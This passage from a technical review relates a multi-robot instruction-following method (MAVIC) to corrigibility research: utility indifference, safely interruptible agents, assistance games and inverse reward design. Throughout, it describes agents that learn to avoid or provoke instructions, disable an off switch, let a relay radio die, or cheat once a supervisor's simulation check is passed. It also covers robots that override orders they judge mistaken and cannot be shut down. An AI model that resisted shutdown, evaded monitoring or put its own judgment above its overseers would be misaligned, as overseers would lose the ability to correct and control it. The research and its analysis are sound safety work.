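The proof also assumes that the physical outcome of a macro-action doesn't depend on whether an instruction arrives. But an interruption stops the robot halfway, and the value of that position depends on what the robot would choose next. If it would resume its walk to the board 60% of the time and otherwise do something worthless, the position is worth 6 points instead of 10. The corrected target therefore matches that of an uninterrupted walk only if the robot would have resumed walking to the board.

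Lin and colleagues go further and state that MAVIC's training converges to a policy that is optimal for every instruction. The theorem does not establish this, because it describes the best policy, not how a team would find it. Even with perfectly accurate values, two robots that learn separately may still have to switch to the small boxes together before either gains.

### Older methods with the same target

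Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning has long used the corrected target. In this setting, an agent learns to reach many goals and receives the current goal as an input. Learning values for objectives other than the current one is an even older idea. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a 2011 system called Horde that learned many value functions in parallel, each with its own reward, while the agent followed some other policy. In 2015, universal value function approximators combined the values for many goals in a single network.

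The usual update for such a network appears in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026):

target = r + γ V(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state and g the goal. With an instruction in place of the goal, and adjusted for the length of a macro-action, this is MAVIC's target. In the standard version, as Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the goal stays the same for a whole episode. There is then never a new goal whose value could enter the update by mistake.

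A closer precedent is HIRO, a method in which goals change during an episode. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained simulated four-legged robots with two policies. The higher-level policy chose a new target position at fixed intervals, and the lower-level one controlled the legs and earned more reward the closer the robot came to the target.

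For each step, they stored the lower policy's old goal and a next goal calculated from it. If a robot at position 2 has to move 5 units forward and reaches position 3, the stored next goal is to move 4 units, which still leads to position 7. The calculation is the same even if the higher policy has just chosen a different target, so the lower policy's update still bootstraps under the old goal, as MAVIC's does.

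So the target is not new. Lin and colleagues' contribution is to apply it to instructions that people give at random times to several robots with macro-actions, and to show how ordinary training fails there. They also prove that the corrected reward preserves the best policy for each instruction. They argue that earlier work on language and reinforcement learning usually left the ordinary update in place, which is consistent with this history because HIRO's goals were positions rather than sentences.

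Other methods deliberately pass value from one goal to the next. In *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022), an agent must reach a series of goals in order. The value of the current goal includes the value of the next one, which encourages the agent to finish each goal in a good position to start the next. The agent also receives its place in the series as an input, because the same situation and goal can have different values depending on what comes afterwards.

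Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, use both kinds of update. Each subgoal in their method lasts a fixed number of steps, and the value function takes the number of steps left as an input. With six steps left, the update bootstraps from the value of the same subgoal with five left. On the last step, it bootstraps from the value of the next subgoal. This makes sense because the agent chooses its own subgoals to serve one overall task, so it should consider the state each one leaves it in.

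A designer may not want robots to plan around people's instructions, but robots that don't may miss something useful. Suppose the kitchen agent cannot stop in time when a ban arrives. Setting out for the board then loses 8 points on average, yet an agent trained with MAVIC still values it at 10 and sets out every time. Similarly, if warehouse workers often changed their minds, robots trained this way would have no incentive to wait somewhere convenient for either order.

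The values that MAVIC adds and subtracts amount to a corrective reward, which an agent receives when its objective changes. The reward is sized so that, in expectation, the agent neither gains nor loses from the change. AI safety researchers had already proposed the same formula because they wanted agents to have no incentive to cause or prevent a change in their instructions.

### Exploration and incentives

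MAVIC corrects what the robots learn from their experience but does not give them new experience, so it does little for a team that has almost never obeyed an instruction. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address exploration of rare instructions.

One of Lin and colleagues' comparison methods trained on complete episodes that had an instruction throughout or none at all, so no update crossed a change of instruction. Compliance in Box Pushing was still only 6%, about the same as with ordinary training. Cross-contamination therefore cannot be the whole reason that the robots ignored the instruction. MAVIC did raise compliance in Box Pushing, but the figure is 50% in their results table and 99% in their text.

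Relabelling, a technique from goal-conditioned learning, is a partial remedy. Andrychowicz and colleagues store each attempt a second time, as if the agent had been trying to reach the state it actually reached. They tested this on a puzzle in which an agent must flip bits in a row, one at a time, to match a target. The agent solved puzzles of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

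Robots in Box Pushing sometimes deliver a small box without being instructed to, especially early in training. A designer could replay those episodes as if someone had asked for the small box, and calculate the reward accordingly. But this requires a learning method that can learn from actions chosen under a different instruction, and the actor-critic method underlying MAVIC can't do that directly. Replaying episodes would also stop helping once the robots delivered only the big box.

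MAVIC's correction also cannot make up for a bonus and penalty that are too small. If they add up to less than the break-even 280 points, a policy that is optimal under the corrected reward still delivers the big box.

Lin and colleagues' own penalty may have been too small in this sense. According to their appendix, 50 points are subtracted from a robot's base reward each time it chooses a macro-action that violates its instruction. To deliver the big box, each robot has to walk to it, possibly turn north, and push twice. The penalty for those three or four choices is 150 or 200 points, so if the big box is worth 300, disobeying still earns at least 100 points, compared with 20 or less for a small box.

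The appendix also has a reward list in which the big box is worth 100 points. At that value, the same penalty would be more than enough. But if the box is worth 300 points, more accurate value estimates would only make the robots more certain to choose it.

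## Making an agent indifferent to a change of orders

An instruction that changes the reward also changes how much a team can expect to earn, so the team may gain by influencing whether it receives the instruction. Suppose the robots in Box Pushing earn 300 points for the big box without an instruction and, with b = p = 200, earn 220 for obeying one. If a person gives the instruction in half of all episodes, the robots average 260 points. If they could move out of earshot and lose only 10 points by doing so, they would raise their average to 290.

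A bonus of 400 reverses the incentive. The robots then earn 420 points when they obey, and average 360 overall. If they could spend 10 points to make the person give the instruction every time, they would average 410.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved a general version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent gets one reward for its normal work and another for shutting down once somebody presses the button. If shutting down earns too little, the agent does better by preventing the press, even if its work suffers somewhat. If shutting down earns too much, the agent does better by causing the press, and if it can't reach the button, it might even do deliberate harm so that its programmers will press it.

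A bonus of 280 would make obeying worth 300 points, the same as delivering the big box, but only at the start of an episode. Near the end, the robots might have time to deliver a small box but not the big one. They would then earn 20 points without the instruction and 300 with it. The bonus therefore has to depend on the situation in which the instruction arrives.

### Paying the difference

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) contains the earliest version of the solution. In its scenario, a person is ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI system at the first sign that it is turning against people. The system could take control of the explosives first. Armstrong wanted to remove its reason for doing so without requiring anyone to understand its goals.

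His method changes the system's utility, u, which is the quantity it maximises. For an event X, such as the explosion, the new utility in every outcome where X happens is

v = u − U(X happens) + U(X does not happen),

where each U is the expected utility given everything that happened before X. The system now expects the same utility either way. Armstrong proved that its decisions before X no longer depend on how likely X is.

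Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply this to an agent whose reward changes from R to R′ at a set time. Just after the change, the agent receives a corrective reward,

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h).

Here h is the history at that point, V*(R, h) is the most the agent could have expected under the old reward, and V(R′, π, h) is what it expects under the new reward with its policy π. In Box Pushing, the team would receive 300 − 220 = 80 points when the instruction arrives if b = p = 200, and would lose 120 if b = 400. The team's expected total is 300 in both cases.

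Their theorem states that an agent maximising R′ + C follows the best policy for R before the change and the best policy for R′ after it. Before the change, the expected value of R′ cancels out, so the agent can increase its expected total only by raising the expected value of R. After the change, C is fixed, so the agent maximises R′ alone.

### The wristband robot

Their example is a robot at a concert venue that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the people who arrive are adults, and the robot's impression of a person's age is right two-thirds of the time. Staff check the ID of 1% of the people the robot judged on sight. If they find a mistake, they correct it and the robot loses 1 point. The robot also loses 1 point whenever it asks for ID itself. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving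 someone without.

A robot that maximises the sum of these rewards gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. A corrective reward at the move from door to bar cancels out the expected bar reward. The figures are averages per person.

| Policy at the door | Total without correction | Total with correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wristbands only for people who look adult | 149/300, or about 0.50 | −1/300 |
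| Wristbands for everyone | 0.99 | −1/200 |

With the correction, the robot does better by giving wristbands only to people who look adult. It still serves drinks properly afterwards, because the correction doesn't depend on what it does at the bar.

### The same two terms in MAVIC

MAVIC's correction matches this formula term by term.

| | Armstrong and O'Rourke | MAVIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added: value under the old objective | V*(R, h) | γ^τ V(h′, c) |
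| Subtracted: value under the new objective | V(R′, π, h) | γ^τ V(h′, c′) |

The discount factor is missing on the left because Armstrong and O'Rourke do not discount rewards. They also use the best achievable value under the old reward, whereas MAVIC uses the critic's estimate for the current policy. These values are equal once the policy is optimal and the critic is accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula covers one change at a set time, while MAVIC applies the correction at every change, whenever it occurs.

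Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to stop agents from manipulating a change of reward, while Lin and colleagues wanted to stop one instruction's rewards from distorting the value estimates for another. These purposes overlap, because an appendix by Armstrong and O'Rourke already uses corrective rewards to help an agent learn accurate values when its policy changes partway through. Lin and colleagues probably arrived at the formula independently. They cite nothing by Armstrong, Orseau or Soares, and they say they were inspired by research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains hidden behaviour into an agent.

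Soares and colleagues explain that the correction needs both terms because the added term removes the incentive to prevent the change and the subtracted term removes the incentive to cause it. Lin and colleagues tested a version of MAVIC in the warehouse that removed the new value without restoring the old one, so that an interruption looked like the end of all reward. Without interruptions, its robots averaged 420 points, about the same as the 423 for full MAVIC. With interruptions, they completed 4.4% of episodes, compared with 96.9% for full MAVIC, and averaged −17 points after a change of instruction, compared with 264. The experiment shows that removing the new value is not enough, although it measured how well the robots worked, not whether they avoided instructions.

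### When a person overrides the agent's actions

Related research leaves the reward alone and changes the agent's actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. If half of its trips outside earn nothing, a trip earns 0.5 points on average, less than it earns by sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

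"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. The agent still has to explore, so people cannot interrupt it every time at first, but the probability of interruption can rise towards 1 as training continues.

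Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it bootstraps. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning rules, use the targets

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′).

Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if a person then forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes, including a forced one.

In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can earn 1 point per step by passing through a place where a person may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by staying away. With γ = 0.5, these options are worth 2 and 1.8 points. If interruptions succeed at least half the time and each takes away that step's point, the value of passing through falls to 1.75 or less. Sarsa therefore learns to stay away, while Q-learning still learns to pass through. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action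 drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

This fix resembles MAVIC because both compute the target as if the interruption had not happened. However, Q-learning's advantage does not apply to Box Pushing, where an instruction changes the reward. If an instruction c′ has just arrived, the best next action is chosen under c′, so the target still mixes two objectives. To avoid this, a designer would have to take the maximum under the old instruction.

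Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment can be safely interruptible. High ability alone therefore doesn't make an agent resist interruption. They leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, for which people would want the agent to prepare by finishing or securing its work.

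### Which algorithms learn to avoid overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms. Two are versions of Sarsa. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the action that was carried out, and "virtual" Sarsa learns from an action drawn from the agent's own policy. The other two are Q-learning and evolution strategies. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward.

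In one test, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal, but the agent could prevent this by first disabling its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
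| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what people would want in both tests. Algorithms that ignored the supervisor's overrides also ignored the effects of the whisky, because overrides and whisky both replace the agent's chosen action with another. A designer can separate the two cases by recording the whisky's effects as part of the environment, so that the agent learns from the move it intended and where it ended up.

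The third test gave the agent a choice between a real task and a simulation. Honest work earned 2 points in the real task and 0 in the simulation. Cheating earned 1 point more in either. Before the agent could act in the real task, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheated, the supervisor aborted the real task, which gave a reward of −3.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation instead and cheated there. Evolution strategies learned to work honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the agents that kept getting caught may be preferable, since they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

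Ordinary training on instructions is closest to empirical Sarsa, because its value estimates include whatever follows an interruption. If robots trained this way could influence when instructions arrive, they could learn to avoid the ones that reduce their reward.

### Learning from a teammate's interruptions

When several agents learn together, one can also learn from interruptions to others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is too close behind. Although Bob's car is never interrupted itself, it learns to follow closely, despite a small penalty. Adam can then no longer brake when there is snow on the road.

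They show that agents avoid this kind of bias if each one learns values for the whole team's joint action with a rule such as Q-learning, but not if each learns values only for its own actions. For example, suppose two agents of the second kind earn a point whenever they choose the same one of two actions, A or B, and one of them normally chooses A 80% of the time. If a person forces that agent to choose B in half of all rounds, it chooses A in only 40%. Its partner then learns that A earns 0.4 points on average and B earns 0.6, and switches to B.

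The remedy is to tell every agent when a person has interrupted any of them and leave the interrupted steps out of training. In the example, the partner would again learn that A is worth 0.8. This works only if the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on how the step turns out. If people interrupted only the steps that led to a particular place, the agents would learn that they could never reach it.

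Lin and colleagues' robots do get such a signal, since a new instruction interrupts all of them and becomes part of what each one observes. But the robots could not discard every step in which an instruction is active, because they need those steps to learn to obey.

### Why an indifferent robot lets its radio run down

Soares and colleagues object that an indifferent agent has no reason to preserve its ability to follow the new objective. Suppose one robot hears the instruction and passes it on to its partner by radio, and keeping the radio charged lowers the team's reward by 1 point. With the joint bonus of 400, the team earns 420 points if both robots go to the small boxes and 10 if only one does. The corrective reward adjusts either total to 300, so charging the radio only loses the team a point.

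| Radio | Reward under the instruction | Corrective reward | Charging | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charged | 420 | −120 | −1 | 299 |
| Flat | 10 | +290 | 0 | 300 |

The robot does better with a radio whose battery is flat, because the compensation rises by exactly as much as the team loses. Soares and colleagues prove that the smallest gain in normal work outweighs any loss under the new objective. Their example is an agent that writes software for construction machinery and would not accept any delay to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

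They doubt that a simple adjustment can solve this, because the compensation is central to the method. Indifference gives an agent no reason to keep the radio charged, whereas an agent that learned something about its task from instructions would have its own reason to do so.

A more practical reply is to take the instruction channel out of the agent's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that stopping one agent is not enough if it has delegated work to others, so overseers also need to track that work. Lin and colleagues' robots already receive each instruction directly from the simulator, so the objection matters more for agents that relay orders or start other agents.

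### Compensation for bad luck

Soares and colleagues found another problem in their version of the correction, which gives the agent the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button always means heads. The correction therefore gives it 10 points for a press, so it expects 10 points however the coin lands.

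The formulas of Armstrong and O'Rourke and of Lin and colleagues avoid this particular trick because they calculate the old value from the history at the moment of the change. If that history includes tails, the old value is zero, and pressing the button gains nothing.

The problem could return when an agent cannot tell that an episode is going badly. Suppose a robot is waiting at the big box, and a person interrupts it only when its partner has wandered off, which the robot cannot see. The critic learns the value of waiting from the uninterrupted episodes, in which the partner was on its way. It would therefore overvalue waiting in the episodes where the partner has wandered off.

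### Removing the correction

Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves point out that an agent able to delete its corrective reward would neither gain nor lose by doing so. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full new value:

C = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) V(R′, π, h).

With ε = 0.01, a team that expects 420 points under the instruction keeps 4.2 of them, which gives it a small stake in the new objective. This also gives the team a reason to charge its radio. If an instruction is certain to come, the total is 303.2 with a charged radio and 300.1 with a flat one, so charging it is worth giving up 1 point. But the 4.2 points also give the team a small incentive to provoke the instruction, and a larger ε strengthens both effects.

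In MAVIC, the correction is part of the training code. Robots that can only move, turn and push cannot delete it, so this objection applies to agents that can modify themselves or their training. Armstrong warned in 2010 that a self-improving system might keep the correction but still change its utility in ways that defeat the correction's purpose.

### Errors in the values

A corrective reward also has to be the right size. If a team will earn 420 points under an instruction but its earnings are estimated at 400, the deduction is 20 points too small, so the team gains 20 points whenever the instruction arrives. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem avoids such errors by assuming that the agent knows the true probabilities of everything that could happen.

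When MAVIC's target extends one macro-action ahead, errors in the new value cancel out, leaving only errors in the old value. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining errors may be large when robots see little of their surroundings or rarely receive an instruction.

An agent with no incentive to resist a new order may still fail to follow it, because indifference does not give it the ability to switch tasks. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six language models by adding to, revising or withdrawing a request while the agent was working on it. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions or gave answers that no longer fitted the request.

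## Reading an instruction as evidence about what people want

Designers who use bonuses, penalties or corrective rewards accept the 300 points for the big box and add something to outweigh or balance them. They could instead program the robots to treat the 300 points as uncertain. A person chose that number, and a person who now says "go to the small boxes" may know something that the number leaves out. The instruction is then evidence that the programmed reward is wrong.

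Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot knows only how probable each value of θ was at the start, and has to infer the rest from what the person does. Later papers call this an assistance game.

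A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. Finding such a pair is usually extremely hard when two agents have private information, but here only θ is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a problem with one decision-maker. They prove that the robot can play optimally if it tracks the current state and its current belief, meaning the probability it gives to each θ. When the robot has nothing more to learn, its best policy is to maximise the average reward under that belief.

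In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the person makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, which are worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they lose 0.02 points on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, which together are worth 50. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

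People in this game sometimes do best by choosing an action for the information it gives the robot. A spoken order is an extreme case, because it moves no boxes and affects the outcome only by informing the robot.

### How one order can outweigh 300 points

Suppose the team, again treated as one decision-maker, considers two possible rewards. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Coded reward | Alternative reward |
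| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before any order | 90% | 10% |
| Value of the big box | 300 | 0 |
| Value of a small box | 20 | 100 |
| Chance that the person says "small boxes" | 2% | 90% |

Before the order, the big box is worth 270 points on average and a small box 28. When the order arrives, Bayes' rule gives

P(alternative | order) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 83%.

A small box is now worth about 87 points and the big box 50, so the team obeys the instruction without needing a bonus.

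The size of the dominant reward still matters. If P is the probability of the alternative after the order, the small box is better only if 100P > 280(1 − P), so P must be above 74%. The order is 45 times as likely under the alternative as under the coded reward, so a team that gave the alternative at least 6% beforehand would push the small box. A team that gave it 5% would end up at 70% and still push the big box.

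A team that is certain of the coded reward never changes its mind, even after a hundred orders. Its prior probability for the alternative is zero, and multiplying zero by 0.9 in Bayes' rule still gives zero, so the team has to attribute each order to the 2% chance of a mistake. A team that gave the alternative one chance in a million would obey after four orders if they were independent, which four orders from one confused person are not.

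An instruction treated as evidence also continues to affect the team's beliefs after the instruction ends. In the 2016 game, θ never changes, so after two orders the team assigns the alternative a probability of more than 99%. It would then go to the small boxes even in an episode without an order. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the base task resumes when an instruction ends, so continuing to act on the instruction would repeat the kitchen agents' mistake. A designer who wants instructions to be temporary has to let θ change over time.

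### Why the coded reward deserves some doubt

The 10% in this example was an assumption. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to work out how much doubt is reasonable. They treat the coded reward as an observation about the intended one. Designers write a reward with particular environments in mind, and they are more likely to choose one that leads to good behaviour there:

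P(coded reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the average intended reward a robot would earn in the designer's environment by following the coded reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing it. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

If two intended rewards call for the same behaviour in the designer's environment, we cannot tell from the coded reward which one the designer meant. Xiao and colleagues scored the big box at 100 points in 2020 and 300 in 2022, and pursuing it was the best plan both times. The score of 300 is therefore good evidence that the big box is better when nobody gives an instruction, but poor evidence of how much better. It is even weaker evidence of what people want once they have asked for something else, unless the designer had instructions in mind when choosing the score.

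Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a target. Its designer had considered only dirt and grass, but lava covered 5% of the test maps' area. Robots that took the coded reward literally often drove through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot could infer that no training map had tested any reward value for lava, so it planned for the worst plausible reward and mostly avoided the lava. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted the readings into the familiar terrains, because the robot then had more trouble identifying what it should be uncertain about.

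Planning for the worst case is a crude way to handle uncertainty, because a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava this way will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In Box Pushing, the worst case is 0 for the big box and 20 for a small one, so a cautious team would choose the small boxes without being told to. The choice also depends on where the zero point of each reward is set. If the designer subtracts 300 from both values under the coded reward, the difference between them stays the same, but the worst cases become 0 for the big box and −280 for a small one, so the cautious team chooses the big box. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be a better use of the uncertainty.

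Designers can also supply more evidence at the start. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method infers a common reward that explains all of them. This made the designers' work easier and improved the robots' performance. In Box Pushing, a designer could write one reward for episodes without instructions and another for each kind of instruction.

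### Combining words with demonstrations

An instruction can also narrow down which reward a person has in mind. *Masked IRL* tests this idea with a robot arm that carries a mug past a person, a laptop and a table. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of 19 measurements, such as the laptop's position, are relevant. Training then penalises the learned reward if it changes when random noise alters an irrelevant measurement. This method needed up to 4.7 times less data than one that used the instruction only as an extra input.

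When an instruction is incomplete, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the person's demonstration with the shortest path to suggest what the person was avoiding. In a test with six preferences, it recovered the full instruction 76.4% of the time. On a real robot arm, the shortfall from the best available path was 44.8% smaller with the learned rewards than with the comparison method.

In Box Pushing, the instruction is already clear, and the robots have to decide how far to trust it over the coded reward.

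### Assistance games with many possible goals

Early experiments on assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. They both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

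PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Its basic version built none of the house, and the best of several modified versions built about 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Some modified versions rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

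Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One part of a network learns to predict the plan, another learns to predict the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both to choose what to do. With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, the assistant built 27% of the house. They then used a more realistic simulated person to compare it with assistants trained by imitation:

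| Assistant | Simulated person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what people do | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the assistant trained to imitate an expert 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed by AssistanceZero's response to corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often broke the other misplaced ones too. An assistant that treated the correction as an order about only those blocks would have left the others in place.

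This is good evidence that inference can work with a very large number of goals. It is weaker evidence about dominant rewards, because every block was worth one point and the assistant did not start with a strong belief in the wrong house.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who play repeatedly while the person's wishes change from round to round. Even with only ten possible wishes, ten signals and ten responses, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Their algorithms find a pair that earns, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm,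 which real people are unlikely to do.

### When the order is a mistake

Some orders are mistakes, and a robot that infers what people want can decline to follow them. Suppose people in Box Pushing are careless and say "small boxes" 10% of the time when the coded reward is right. The order then raises the probability that the alternative reward is right to only 50%. The big box is worth 150 points and a small box 60, so the team disobeys the order.

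Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this trade-off with a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. They define the robot's autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person's orders. If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its average estimate of the reward never does worse than obeying, and does better overall if the person makes mistakes. The best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

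A wrong model can reverse this. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a model that lacked some of the features the person cared about. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes earned less than one that always obeyed. In Box Pushing, a person might want the big box left alone because somebody is standing behind it. If the robots' possible rewards mention only boxes, none of them explains the order well, and the robots may conclude that the person made a mistake. In the simulations, adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

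Milli and colleagues suggest three precautions. A designer can give the robot too many features rather than too few. The robot can also choose the reward that makes the person's orders most likely, without weighing it by a prior. In the Box Pushing example, it would then choose the alternative reward even if that reward's prior probability were tiny. Finally, the robot can start with a trial period, such as ten orders, in which it always obeys and checks how often its model can explain an order. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err towards obedience for now.

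Asking is often better than obeying or refusing. Suppose the team replies "Are you sure?", and the person says yes 90% of the time if the order was right and 10% of the time if it was a mistake. A yes raises the probability of the alternative from 50% to 90%, so the team goes to the small boxes, while a no lowers it to 10%, so the team pushes the big box. The team averages 181 points this way, compared with 150 if it ignores the order without asking, so asking is better if it reduces the score by less than 31 points.

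### When the robot's starting beliefs are wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that these results rely on the part of the program most likely to contain errors. In one of his games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action either gains 2 points or loses 50. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54 points, so it takes that action whatever it learns about θ.

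This loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 points per game, which is more than the person can gain in the other games. Letting the person order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey. An override that forces the robot to shut down helps, because the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. The average is then 0.9 points. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the override does not work, the average is negative again.

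Carey notes that a mistaken prior can cause the same failure as a mistyped sign. He also shows how the trial period can miss an error. If the robot's model records a good action and a bad one as the same action, the robot predicts every order perfectly and then carries out the bad one. He recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the robot, so that a shutdown does not depend on the rest of the program being correct.

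Even without a programming error, a robot can be impossible to correct if it reads people too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with two stacked blocks, to which a person and a robot each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A only 20%. It assumes that people build as if they were alone, so someone who wants B is equally likely to start with either block. If the person puts a block at the side, the probability of A rises to

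0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%,

and the robot completes B. If the person puts a block on top, the robot completes B as well. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds on the wrong shape, the person cannot get A.

The robot can fix this by assuming that the person expects it to interpret their actions. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because the robot would then be less likely to respond wrongly, so a block at the side must mean that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if the person is fully rational, this assumption corrects the robot's belief from any starting point short of certainty, as long as each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward.

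Spoken orders should meet these conditions easily. To read orders this way, the Box Pushing team must assume that people hardly ever say "small boxes" by accident. If the team lowers its estimate of that chance from 2% to 0.1%, it will obey even if it gave the alternative only a 0.4% chance beforehand. But it will also obey nearly every slip of the tongue. The method would not help with Carey's mistyped sign either, since that robot can be right about θ and still prefer the risky action.

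### Orders that are only a means

A person may have a temporary reason for an instruction. Suppose someone sends the robots to the small boxes because a forklift is about to move the big one. If the robots conclude from this that small boxes are worth 100 points, they will keep delivering them after the forklift has gone.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even slightly confusing means with ends can be very harmful. In their example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant state, which loses 1 point, to reach a large reward, and then wait a long time before trying again. If the reward is 100 points and the wait averages 100 steps, repeating the cycle earns about 0.97 points per step. But suppose the learned reward mistakenly gives the unpleasant state 5 points because it leads somewhere good. Staying there then seems to earn 5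 points per step, compared with about 1 for the full cycle, so the agent stays forever and actually loses 1 point per step. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this confusion, because people choose partly for what they expect to happen later.

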